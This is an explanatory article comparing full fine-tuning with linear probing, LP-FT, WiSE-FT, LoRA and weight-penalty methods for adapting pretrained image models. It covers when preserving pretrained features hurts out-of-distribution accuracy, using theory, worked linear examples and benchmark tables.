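# When preserving pretrained features hurts out-of-distribution performance

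## What is being compared when pretrained features are preserved?

Engineers usually build an image classifier by adapting a neural network that has already learned from a very large collection of images, a stage called pretraining. They adapt it to their own task with a much smaller set of labelled examples, and this may change the network a great deal or hardly at all. The amount of change affects the classifier's accuracy, and the effect can differ between images like the labelled examples and images unlike them.

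Suppose a team wants to use a network pretrained on web photographs to classify land and building use in satellite images. The team has labels only for North America but plans to use the classifier in Africa. FMoW-WILDS, a public dataset in the *WILDS* (2020) benchmark collection, comes close to this case. It contains satellite images from five world regions in 62 categories of building or land use, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas.

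### Ways of adapting a pretrained model

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The larger part, with weights B, turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, g_B(x). The smaller part, the output layer or head, computes a weighted sum of the features for each category. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) write the classifier as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where v represents the output layer. Pretraining supplies B, but the team has to find v because the web photographs came without land-use labels.

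In full fine-tuning, the team attaches a new output layer, usually with random weights, and trains v and B together on the North American images. In linear probing, the team freezes B and trains only v, which for a classifier is typically logistic regression on the frozen features. Probing takes little compute and leaves the features undamaged, but it cannot add new ones. If no weighted sum of the frozen features separates a hospital from a shopping mall, a probe will keep confusing the two however many labelled images the team collects. In that case, the property that would separate them is a missing feature.

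LP-FT first fits a linear probe, then trains all the weights starting from the probe's output layer. The features can move in the second stage, but they tend to move little because the output layer already fits them. On one dataset of animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues measured an average displacement of 0.0188 under full fine-tuning and 0.0011 under LP-FT. LP-FT counts as a preserving method because of this effect, even though it trains every weight.

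Other methods are designed to preserve pretrained features. One approach lets all the weights change but penalizes their distance from the pretrained values. Ordinary weight decay adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, which pulls every weight toward zero. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) replaces this term with (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖², where w⁰ holds the pretrained weights. It keeps ordinary weight decay only for the new output layer, which has no pretrained weights.

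Weight interpolation is applied after fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the model's weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, and after, θ₁, to give (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. The paper recommends α = 0.5 when there is no basis for choosing another value. The starting model must already be able to classify, and the paper mainly uses CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. CLIP can classify images without training on the task by comparing an image with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picking the best match. Its accuracy when used this way is called zero-shot accuracy.

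Low-rank adapters freeze the pretrained weights and train a small correction to them. In *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a layer with pretrained matrix W₀ computes W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW is the product of two thin matrices of rank r. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, rank 4 means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

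Each of the last three methods has an adjustable setting (the strength of the penalty, the mixing coefficient, the rank). At one end of its range, each method becomes full fine-tuning, though LoRA does so only roughly. A result such as "full fine-tuning beat LoRA" therefore applies to LoRA at the rank tested, and a preserving method that loses at one setting may win at another. Recent papers still use preserving methods as baselines. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) includes LP-FT and a LoRA variant among its baselines, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares a new method with WiSE-FT.

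### Three distributions and two distances

The example uses three datasets: the web photographs used in pretraining, the North American satellite images used to train the classifier, and the African satellite images used to test it. Each is a sample from a distribution. Test images are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the task's training data, as held-out North American images do, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The pretraining data doesn't affect this classification, so a new satellite image of Ohio is ID even if almost none of the web photographs resemble it.

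Pretraining distance is how much the task's data differ from the pretraining data. Here, the pretraining data are web photographs and the task's data are satellite images. Shift size is how much the OOD test data differ from the task's training data. Here, the training data come from North America and the test data come from Africa. Either can be large while the other is small.

| Pretraining data | Task training data | Test data | Pretraining distance | Shift size |
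|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | Satellite images, North America | Satellite images, Africa | Large | Large |
| Satellite images | Satellite images, North America | Satellite images, Africa | Small | Large |
| Web photographs | Satellite images, North America | New satellite images, North America | Large | None |
| Web photographs | Photographs of objects | Similar photographs, collected again | Small | Small |

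Which row applies depends on how a dataset is split as well as which dataset it is. In the usual split of FMoW-WILDS, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes it, the training images come from around the world, including Africa, and date from 2002 to 2013, while the OOD test images date from 2016 to 2018. Kumar and colleagues instead train on images from North America and test on images from Africa and Europe, so their split matches the example.

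Researchers can roughly measure both distances. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the shift between world regions. It uses optimal transport, which matches one collection of images to another so that the total difference between the matched images, or between their locations, is as small as possible. The paper gives the example of houses in the United States and Egypt, which look different from above because their architecture, street plans and surroundings differ. Across 25 countries in FMoW-WILDS, a version of the distance that uses only the coordinates, passed through a pretrained location model, had a rank correlation of about 0.65 (in absolute value) with the accuracy lost when a model trained in one country classifies images from another. This result shows that larger shifts tend to reduce accuracy more, but it doesn't show which adaptation method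 loses the least accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all their image models.

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) uses the same kind of measure for pretraining distance, comparing ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, with several fine-tuning datasets. But distance between images is only a stand-in for how similar the tasks are. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) judge the similarity of two tasks by how well the pretrained features represent the new one. On that view, satellite images could look nothing like holiday photographs and still be close to them if the edges and textures learned from the photographs are enough to tell land uses apart.

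Papers often use "domain shift" for both pretraining distance and the shift between training and test data, which causes confusion. *AdapterTune* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning beat its low-rank adapters in four of fifteen settings, and attributes those four to a small network combined with a "large domain shift". That shift is from ImageNet to images of house numbers and food, so it is a pretraining distance. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) cites the finding that full fine-tuning can do worse than probing under large shifts between training and test data, and infers that full fine-tuning may be the wrong choice when the target domain is far from the source domain. The opposite may well be true. Kumar and colleagues began their satellite test with a model pretrained on unlabelled satellite images, as in the second row of the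 table, and wrote that with ImageNet pretraining they would expect fine-tuning to do better, if anything. They did not run that experiment, but their expectation suggests that a large pretraining distance may favour full fine-tuning, even though a large shift between training and test data favours the probe.

### The usual finding and the claim against it

Most later work starts from a 2022 finding by Kumar and colleagues, who trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than linear probing on ID data (85.1% against 82.9%) but about 7 points less accurate on OOD data (59.3% against 66.2%). LP-FT, which applies linear probing and then full fine-tuning, had the best average on both, at 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD. Kumar and colleagues attribute the OOD loss to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning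 changes the features in the directions that the training data cover and leaves the others as they were, so that one output layer no longer suits both.

This result is a historical starting point, and it is narrower than later citations tend to suggest. Four of the ten OOD test sets share the same ImageNet training data, and Kumar and colleagues ran each ImageNet configuration only once, so the averages do not rest on ten independent trials. They also limited the result to cases with good pretrained features and a large shift, and *FACT* (2026) still repeats both conditions. Their own theory allows the opposite outcome when those conditions are not met. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, observe that theoretical work has mostly dealt with keeping and reusing pretrained features, although some tasks need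 a feature that pretraining did not supply.

The claim is that full fine-tuning can have higher OOD accuracy than a method that preserves pretrained features, given the same pretrained model, training data and tuning effort. In the example, both classifiers start from the same network pretrained on web photographs and learn from the same North American images, but the fully fine-tuned one makes fewer mistakes on images from Africa.

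Experiments most easily go wrong in giving each method "the same tuning effort". Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, substantially alter OOD accuracy, and that ID accuracy does not reveal the best values. More aggressive fine-tuning can raise ID accuracy while greatly lowering OOD accuracy. A method may therefore lose a comparison only because of a badly chosen learning rate. Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning on most datasets, tuned the probe's regularisation, and used ID validation accuracy to choose the settings. On ImageNet they randomly cropped and flipped the images for full fine-tuning but not for the probe. This difference did not disadvantage full fine-tuning, which did even worse without the cropping and flipping.

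Higher ID accuracy without preservation does not establish that preserving pretrained features hurts OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* found a strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across many models, but Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, point out that pretrained models can depart from the line on which models trained from scratch lie. In the ten-shift averages, the ranking of full fine-tuning and probing reverses between ID and OOD. Higher ID accuracy with preservation likewise does not establish that preservation helps OOD. Li and colleagues recommended their penalty based on results on test images from the same databases as the training images, so their gains are ID gains.

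Beating training from scratch also doesn't show that a method is the best way to adapt a pretrained model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet alone. They measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its ID accuracy would predict, based on the trend among models trained from scratch. This measures the benefit of pretraining under a given shift, but not which adaptation method works best. On the animal dataset mentioned above, full fine-tuning scored 77.8% OOD, far ahead of training from scratch at 58.2% but behind the linear probe at 82.2%. Effective robustness also differs from accuracy, since a weak classifier can exceed a low prediction and still make more mistakes than a strong one.

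In the remaining case, a method wins with the help of labelled data from the place where it will be used. If the team buys labels for some African images and trains on them, Africa becomes part of the training distribution and the test is no longer OOD in the same sense. A milder form, which is easier to overlook, is to train only on North America but use labelled African images to choose the learning rate or when to stop. When Kumar and colleagues did this as a check, the probe stayed ahead on average (67.1% against 61.3%), but full fine-tuning did better on the satellite images. Such a win shows that good settings for full fine-tuning exist, but a team with labels only for North America has no way of knowing which they are.

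## Why can frozen features lose, in theory?

Learning-rate tuning can't bias a comparison between methods in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Training can follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and algebra then gives the test error. Kumar and colleagues used such a model to explain why linear probing can beat full fine-tuning on OOD data when the pretrained features are good. Their theorems don't cover poor features, but small examples that can be solved by hand in the same model fill part of that gap.

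### The two-layer linear model

The model keeps the two parts v and B described earlier but makes the features linear. It predicts v·Bx, where the matrix B turns the d coordinates of an input x into k features. Kumar and colleagues suggest thinking of d as about 10,000 and k as about 100. The correct output is v⋆·B⋆x, without noise, for both ID and OOD data, so the same ideal features B⋆ work for both. Combining v⋆ and B⋆ gives w⋆, the true function's weight on each coordinate.

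Pretraining gives features B₀ at a distance ε from B⋆. Rotating the features doesn't change this distance, since an output layer can undo a rotation. With one feature, ε is the distance between two vectors of length 1, and it grows with the angle between them.

The training inputs all lie in a subspace S with m dimensions, perhaps 5,000. The OOD inputs vary in every direction, including those perpendicular to S. In the satellite example, S would contain the kinds of variation that occur in North American images, and the perpendicular directions would be kinds that occur only in African images. In this theory, a large shift means that the test data vary in directions in which the training data did not.

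Linear probing fits the output weights v by least squares, while full fine-tuning starts from a random or zero v₀ and updates both v and the feature matrix B. The gradient for B has the training inputs as a factor, so it is zero in every direction perpendicular to those inputs, and fine-tuning never changes the features of an input perpendicular to S. Fine-tuning also keeps the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ at its initial value, so v cannot change much unless B changes too.

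Together, these facts mean that full fine-tuning usually can't make correct predictions both inside and outside S. The features outside S don't change from their pretrained values, so predictions there can be right only if v gets close to v⋆. But v usually starts far from v⋆, and if it moves that far, the coupling forces a large change in the features inside S, which makes the predictions there wrong.

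### What the theorems settle

Theorem 3.3 turns this argument into a lower bound on the OOD error of full fine-tuning:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD data. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over those data, and its smallest singular value σ_min(Σ) is large when the OOD inputs vary widely in every direction. θ_max measures the angle between the pretrained features and the directions outside S. Its cosine is zero if some combination of the features responds only to directions inside S, and then the theorem does not apply. The factor 1/√k weakens the bound as the number of features k grows.

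The quantity φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²| measures the misalignment between the initial output layer and the ideal one. It is zero if v₀ = v⋆ and usually large if v₀ is random, which is why Kumar and colleagues attribute the damage to the untrained output layer. The terms in ‖w⋆‖ adjust for the overall size of the true function. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it.

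The last term, −ε, lowers the bound as the pretrained features get worse, which is surprising because worse features should make fine-tuning's error larger. Kumar and colleagues explain that the error already in B₀ and the change that fine-tuning makes could cancel. They think this is unlikely but could not rule it out. Once ε is large enough, the bracket is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

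Theorem 3.5 shows that as B₀ approaches B⋆, the ratio of probing's OOD error to full fine-tuning's goes to zero in probability. The square root of the probe's OOD error is at most a constant times ε, so it shrinks as the features improve, while fine-tuning's error stays above a positive constant. The theorem assumes more training directions than features and excludes a few special angles between the ideal features and S. For Gaussian inputs, Kumar and colleagues also derive a threshold for ε below which probing has lower OOD error.

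On ID data, by contrast, full fine-tuning can do better than the probe when the features are imperfect, meaning that no output layer on B₀ reproduces the true function. It can adjust the features until it fits the training data exactly, and the probe cannot. By Proposition 3.6, fine-tuning then has lower ID error with probability 1, provided that training converges to a local minimum and another mild condition on angles holds. With perfect features, both methods reach zero ID error.

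No theorem in the paper establishes which method has lower OOD error when ε is large. Proving that fine-tuning wins would require an upper bound on its OOD error and a lower bound on the probe's, but the paper has a lower bound for fine-tuning and an upper bound for the probe. Kumar and colleagues write that they could not find an upper bound for fine-tuning with imperfect features, because its path has no closed form except in very special cases. The ID result does not fill this gap, since an exact fit inside S implies nothing about the directions outside it.

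### One feature and one unseen direction

One of those special cases has two input coordinates and a single feature, so the prediction is v(B₁x₁ + B₂x₂). The training inputs lie on the x₁ axis and the OOD inputs on the x₂ axis, with variance 1. Pretraining gives a vector B₀ of length 1, and v starts at 0.

Suppose the true weight on x₁ is 1. The training error is then proportional to (vB₁ − 1)², and gradient flow changes v at a rate proportional to B₁(1 − vB₁) and B₁ at a rate proportional to v(1 − vB₁). Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by B₁ gives the same number, so v² and B₁² change at the same rate. Since B₂ doesn't change, v² − |B|² stays at its starting value of 0 − 1 = −1, which is enough to find where training ends.

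We start with a good feature, B₀ = (0.707, 0.707), which points at 45°, the same direction as the true function (1, 1). The probe fits the training data when 0.707v = 1, so v = 1.414. Its weight on x₂ is then 1.414 × 0.707 = 1, which matches the true function, so its OOD error is 0.

Full fine-tuning also ends with vB₁ = 1, but it must also satisfy v² − B₁² = −1 + 0.707² = −0.5. Substituting B₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + 0.5v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.884 and B₁ ≈ 1.132. The weight on x₂ is 0.884 × 0.707 ≈ 0.625 where it should be 1, and the squared error is about 0.14. In this minimal example of feature distortion, the feature grew along x₁, so v reached only 0.884 instead of 1.414, which made the prediction along x₂ too small.

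An example of a bad feature is B₀ = (0.5, 0.866), which points at 60°, when the true function is (1, 0.2) and hardly depends on x₂. The probe has v = 2, which puts a weight of 1.732 on x₂ and gives a squared error of about 2.35. With fine-tuning, v satisfies v⁴ + 0.25v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.940, the weight on x₂ is about 0.814, and the squared error is about 0.38.

Fine-tuning has much lower error here, but it has learned nothing about x₂, because no training input varied in that direction. Its error is lower because a smaller output weight happens to shrink a response that was far too strong. With this feature, fine-tuning has lower error when the true weight on x₂ is below about 1.27, the midpoint between 0.814 and 1.732, and probing does when it is above.

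Swapping the feature and the true function shows that fine-tuning's earlier advantage was partly luck. Let B₀ point along (1, 0.2) and let the true function be (1, 1.732). The distance ε is still about 0.82 and the probe's error is still about 2.35, but fine-tuning's error is now about 2.49, because the response along x₂ was already too weak and fine-tuning weakened it further. The probe now has the lower error, even though ε is the same in both problems and the bracket in Theorem 3.3 is negative in both.

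The exact errors also depend on the starting weight. If v starts at 1 in the good case, the conserved quantity is 0 and fine-tuning's OOD error falls from 0.14 to about 0.04. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives exact solutions for a minimal model in which the layers' initial scales and learning rates set such conserved quantities, which determine how far the features change.

LP-FT gives the same result as probing in this example. The probe already fits the training data exactly, so the gradient in the second stage is zero and the weights do not change. The OOD error of LP-FT is therefore 0 with the good feature and 2.35 with the bad one. Proposition 3.7 generalizes the good-feature result by showing that, with perfect features, LP-FT keeps an OOD error of zero throughout training, while full fine-tuning from a random output layer does not. With poor features, LP-FT cannot correct them if the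 probe fits the training data perfectly. Probes on real networks usually leave some training error, so the second stage does change the features.

### A feature that the training data can supply

Fine-tuning can beat frozen features by learning something only if the training data contains what the pretrained features lack. In a simple example, the input has three independent coordinates with mean zero, and the single pretrained feature B₀ = (1, 0, 0) responds only to x₁. The true function is (1, 1, 0), so the task also needs x₂. The coordinates have variances 1, 0.1 and 0 in the training data, and 0.1, 1 and 0 in the OOD test data.

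In the satellite example, x₁ might be the outline of a building, which a model can also learn from web photographs, and x₂ might be roofing material, which varies little across North America but a great deal across Africa. The shift makes variation that was rare in training common at test time, but it doesn't add a new direction.

The probe sets v = 1, which gives x₁ the correct weight, but no value of v makes its prediction depend on x₂. Its error is therefore the variance of x₂, which is 0.1 ID and 1.0 OOD. Full fine-tuning receives a gradient along x₂ because x₂ varies a little in the training data, and it continues until vB = (1, 1, 0). Since training starts from v = 0, the conserved quantity requires v² − 2/v² = −1, so v = 1 and B = (1, 1, 0). Fine-tuning has added x₂ to the feature, and its error is zero both ID and OOD.

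LP-FT also reaches zero error. The probe leaves a training error of 0.1, and fine-tuning then changes the features to reduce it. Freezing the features loses in this example, but a preserving method need not lose if it lets them move far enough.

The problem is hard to detect from ID accuracy. The probe's ID error is a tenth of its OOD error, and it can be even smaller if x₁ and x₂ are correlated in the training data. With a covariance of 0.3, the probe raises v to 1.3, using x₁ as a proxy for x₂, and its ID error falls to 0.01. If the two coordinates are independent at test time, its OOD error remains about 1.0.

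Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, give an exact account of this kind of substitution. In their model, pretraining finds the main directions of variation in unlabelled data and discards the rest, and a linear regression then learns the task from the directions that remain. Part of the error comes from signal that the regression cannot recover. Another part, which they call leaked signal, arises when a discarded direction is correlated with a retained one and the regression assigns the discarded direction's effect to the retained one. They test on data from the same distribution as the labelled training data, so their formulas do not cover cases where the correlation no longer holds.

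Fine-tuning wins in the example assuming that labels are noiseless and training runs to convergence. The gradient along x₂ is proportional to the variance of x₂, which is 0.1, so fine-tuning learns x₂ slowly, and stopping when ID error has nearly levelled off may be too soon. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², the fitted weight on x₂ has a variance of roughly σ²/(0.1n). At test time x₂ has variance 1, so this adds about 10σ²/n to the OOD error. Fine-tuning keeps its advantage only if n is larger than about 10σ².

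*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) reaches a related conclusion for linear source and target tasks. The number of examples that fine-tuning needs depends on the size of the difference between the two tasks and on how that difference lines up with the main directions of variation in the target data. In the example, the whole difference lies along x₂, which barely varies, so learning it takes many examples.

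Now suppose the true function also depends on x₃, making it (1, 1, 1), and x₃ is always 0 in training but has variance 1 at test time. The pretrained feature ignores x₃, and fine-tuning gets no gradient along it, so neither method puts any weight there. This adds 1.0 to each method's OOD error, bringing the totals to 2.0 for probing and 1.0 for fine-tuning. If the pretrained feature lacks only x₃, so that the true function is (1, 0, 1), the two methods tie.

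| Property that the task needs | Example | Probing, OOD error | Full fine-tuning, OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the pretrained features | B₀ at 45°, truth (1, 1) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Missing, but varies in the training data | B₀ = (1, 0, 0), truth (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Missing, and constant in the training data | B₀ = (1, 0, 0), truth (1, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Weak pretraining is therefore not enough for full fine-tuning to win. The lower two rows of the table have the same pretrained feature and the same distance ε, because the ideal direction is 45° from B₀ in both. They differ only in whether the missing property can be learned from the training data. The bad feature at 60° also lacks something that can't be learned from the training data. The methods don't tie there because the feature already responds to the unseen direction, so whichever method happens to scale that response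 better performs better.

### Later theory of transfer with poor features

Several later papers drop the assumption that the pretrained features are nearly ideal. The three discussed next use test inputs from the same distribution as the task's training inputs, so their results concern ID error. They are still useful here because they work out when a missing feature adds more error than learning it from limited data would.

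Tahir and colleagues study deep linear networks with Gaussian inputs. The network first learns a source task from unlimited data and then a target task from n examples. Each task is a single direction in d-dimensional space, with an angle θ between them. When pretraining starts from very small weights, the features collapse onto the source direction and lose everything else. A linear probe can then express only multiples of the source task, and its expected error is

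sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

More target data shrinks the second term but cannot eliminate the first. A ridge penalty on the output layer, a common remedy for unstable regression, only increases the error.

Fine-tuning has no such floor, but it has to estimate many more directions from noisy data. For n below d, the formula of Tahir and colleagues for its error works out to

2(1 − n/d)(1 − cos θ) + σ²(n/d)/(1 − n/d).

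The paper compares each method with training from scratch. Together, its two formulas imply that, without noise and when the number of examples n and the dimension d are large, fine-tuning beats probing once n/d exceeds (1 − cos θ)/2. At θ = 45°, that is about 15 examples for every 100 dimensions.

Adding some noise changes the results little while the number of examples, n, is well below d. With d = 500, σ = 0.2 and an angle of 45°, probing has an error of about 0.51 and fine-tuning 0.53 at 50 examples. At 250 examples, the errors are 0.50 and 0.33. As n approaches d, unregularized fine-tuning starts to fit the noise, and its error rises sharply. The error falls again above d, and from about 540 examples onward it stays below that of probing. By then, the fine-tuned network no longer depends on pretraining and performs exactly like one trained from scratch.

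Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They built the source task by deleting some of the hidden units that the target task uses. The error floor for frozen features rose as they deleted more units.

The permanent floor depends on how completely pretraining discards what the source task does not need. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks. Its "fine-tuning" keeps the pretrained features frozen, so it is closer to linear probing. In the paper's linear model, pretraining on unlimited source data strengthens the source direction and keeps all the others. These frozen features never do worse than a linear model trained from scratch on the target task. Success requires substantial overlap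 between the target and source tasks only when pretraining changes the features very strongly.

Lauditi and colleagues also find that, with little source data, strong feature learning fits noise in the source sample, and frozen features carry that noise into the target task. In this case, relearning the features on the target task often did better than freezing them, including on real image datasets. Features may therefore be poor because pretraining discarded information or because it learned noise, and the distance ε does not distinguish these causes.

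Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, directly compare full fine-tuning with probing. They train small networks on synthetic tasks and control how many features the pretraining task and the new task share. Their theory covers "diagonal" linear networks, in which each input has its own path to the output, and networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They reset the output layer before fine-tuning.

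Lippl and Lindsey show that fine-tuning behaves as if it penalized old and new features differently. For a feature that was strong in pretraining, the penalty is roughly the square of its new weight divided by its old one, so reusing the feature adds little penalty. For a feature that pretraining did not use, the penalty is roughly proportional to the absolute size of the new weight, which favours solutions with only a few new features. For ReLU networks, they derive the penalty by assuming that training finds the solution with the smallest change in weights, which they present as an approximation to what gradient descent does.

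The experiments support this account. In one set, each task used 40 of 1,000 inputs, and the two tasks shared 20 or 30 of them. Full fine-tuning beat probing and training from scratch because it could reuse the shared inputs and learn the few new ones. When the tasks shared all their features, probing did about as well as fine-tuning in the diagonal networks and better in the ReLU networks. So fine-tuning had the advantage when pretraining supplied only some of the features the task needed and the rest were few enough to learn from the available data.

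The synthetic inputs in all three of these analyses vary equally in every direction, so any missing feature becomes learnable with enough labelled examples. The last row of the table therefore describes only a temporary shortage of data. More data may not help a team that trains on one continent and tests on another, because additional images from North America may never include the variation that matters in Africa.

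## Does full fine-tuning win whenever pretrained features are weak?

In the linear model, full fine-tuning can win under distribution shift when the pretrained features are weak, but it can win by learning what those features lack only if the training data contain it. The most direct way to test this on real images is to replace the pretrained network with a worse one and keep the task, training images and test images the same.

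### The same task with better and worse features

Kumar and colleagues did this with Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs. Each of its 17 categories has different kinds of animal in the training and OOD images. For "bear", the training images show black bears and sloth bears, and the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. The pretrained networks came from MoCo, which trains a network without labels by having it match altered copies of the same photograph. The OOD accuracies given earlier, 82.2% for linear probing and 77.8% for full fine-tuning, came from the second version, MoCo-v2. With a MoCo-v1 network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning did better, reaching 71% against 66% for linear probing.

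Both methods did worse with the weaker features, but the probe lost about 16 points OOD and full fine-tuning lost about 7. On ID images, the probe fell from 96.5% to 92%, while full fine-tuning fell only from 97.1% to 96%. Fine-tuning apparently made up for some of what the weaker features lacked, and part of that improvement carried over to animals that were not in the fine-tuning data. The theory predicts this when a missing feature varies in the training data.

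This is the cleanest evidence for the claim, but it comes from one pair of networks on one dataset. Kumar and colleagues give the MoCo-v1 results as whole numbers without error bars, and they report no LP-FT result for MoCo-v1. A preserving method that lets the features change a little might have done as well as full fine-tuning.

Kumar and colleagues also tested two CLIP models on Living-17. With a CLIP network of the same architecture as the MoCo-v2 one, the probe scored 78.6% OOD and full fine-tuning 67.3%. With a larger CLIP model, the scores were 87.6% and 81.5%. They conclude that the probe's OOD lead grows as pretrained features improve. But if feature quality is measured by the probe's OOD accuracy, the lead is largest (11.3 points) for the second-weakest of the four models, so the kind of pretraining seems to matter too.

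### Full fine-tuning can also win with good features

Full fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy in two of the ten shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested, and both shifts were small. They were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new test sets for CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, collected in nearly the same way as the originals. The table gives the accuracies for all the shifts except the satellite images, ordered from full fine-tuning's largest lead to its largest deficit.

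| Training data | OOD test data | Probing, ID | Full fine-tuning, ID | Probing, OOD | Full fine-tuning, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 91.8 | 97.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| Entity-30 (30 broad categories) | Other subtypes | 90.6 | 93.6 | 63.2 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL (similar classes, another source) | 91.8 | 97.3 | 85.1 | 82.4 |
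| Living-17 | Other subtypes | 96.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 79.7 | 81.7 | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 79.7 | 81.7 | 45.7 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 79.7 | 81.7 | 70.6 | 52.4 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, paintings, clip art | 89.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 55.5 |

The two CIFAR-10 rows start from the same MoCo-v2 network and use the same training images. The probe trails full fine-tuning by 5.5 points ID, so the frozen features clearly lack something needed for CIFAR-10. The gap grows to 9.6 points on CIFAR-10.1, but on STL the probe leads by 2.7. So the frozen features' weakness on ID data did not determine which method did better OOD. LP-FT beat both methods on both OOD test sets, with 93.5% on CIFAR-10.1 and 90.7% on STL.

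DomainNet is unusual because full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing in-distribution as well. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 sketches may be too small. They started from CLIP, whose pretraining images include both photographs and sketches. They write that pretraining on ImageNet alone gives poor features for DomainNet, and that they would not necessarily expect linear probing to win in that case. As with the satellite images, they did not run the comparison.

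### Larger pretraining sets

A second way to vary feature quality is to vary the amount of pretraining data. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* does this with eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, digitally corrupted images and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. The researchers fine-tune a classifier on one variant and test it on the other seven. Their robustness-improvement score for variant i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

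RI_i = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} (A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j))

Here n is 8, A_pre^(j) is the accuracy on variant j before fine-tuning, and A_i^(j) is the accuracy on variant j after fine-tuning on variant i. The mean of the eight scores, mRI, summarizes how much OOD accuracy a method gains or loses.

All the models in the next table use the ViT-B/16 transformer architecture. The first two learned from labelled images with extra data augmentation, and the other two from captioned images. Every model was then trained on ImageNet-1K before the benchmark began. The starting accuracies are averages over the eight variants.

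| First pretraining set | Number of images | Accuracy before | Change after full fine-tuning (mRI) | Change after probing (mRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Over 1 million | 42.7 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 57.8 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's image-caption data | 400 million | 60.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5 | −38.1 | −2.0 |

Full fine-tuning beats the probe only with the smallest pretraining set, ImageNet-1K, as the claim would predict. The margin is just 0.6 points (1.4 versus 0.8, averaged over three random seeds), but it is stable, with standard errors that round to zero. On the same model, the looser preserving methods did better than full fine-tuning, with LP-FT gaining 2.3 points and WiSE-FT 3.6.

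The result also depends on the architecture. On the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet-1K, full fine-tuning lost 5.2 points while the probe lost 7.3 and 11.2. On two other transformers with the same pretraining set, ViT-B/32 and ViT-S/16, the probe did better than full fine-tuning by 1.1 and 3.5 points. WiSE-FT again beat full fine-tuning on all four models.

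Some of the gains may not reflect robustness. Three of the eight variants are altered copies of the same ImageNet validation images, and two others share some images, so fine-tuning on one variant can expose a model to the content of another. On the ImageNet-1K transformer, full fine-tuning gained the most (5.9 points) after training on the corrupted images, one of the three altered sets. After training on ImageNet-A, which uses separate photographs, full fine-tuning lost 4.0 points and the probe lost 0.1.

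### Do strong models lose more because they have more to lose?

A model that starts at 61.5% can fall further than one that starts at 42.7%, so the higher start could explain part of the pattern. The researchers find this explanation insufficient. The ImageNet-21K model starts less than 4 points below the LAION-2B model but loses 5.5 points, while the LAION-2B model loses 38.1. A higher start also would not by itself make a model finish lower, yet after full fine-tuning the LAION-2B model scores about 23%, far below the 44% of the ImageNet-1K model, which started almost 19 points behind it.

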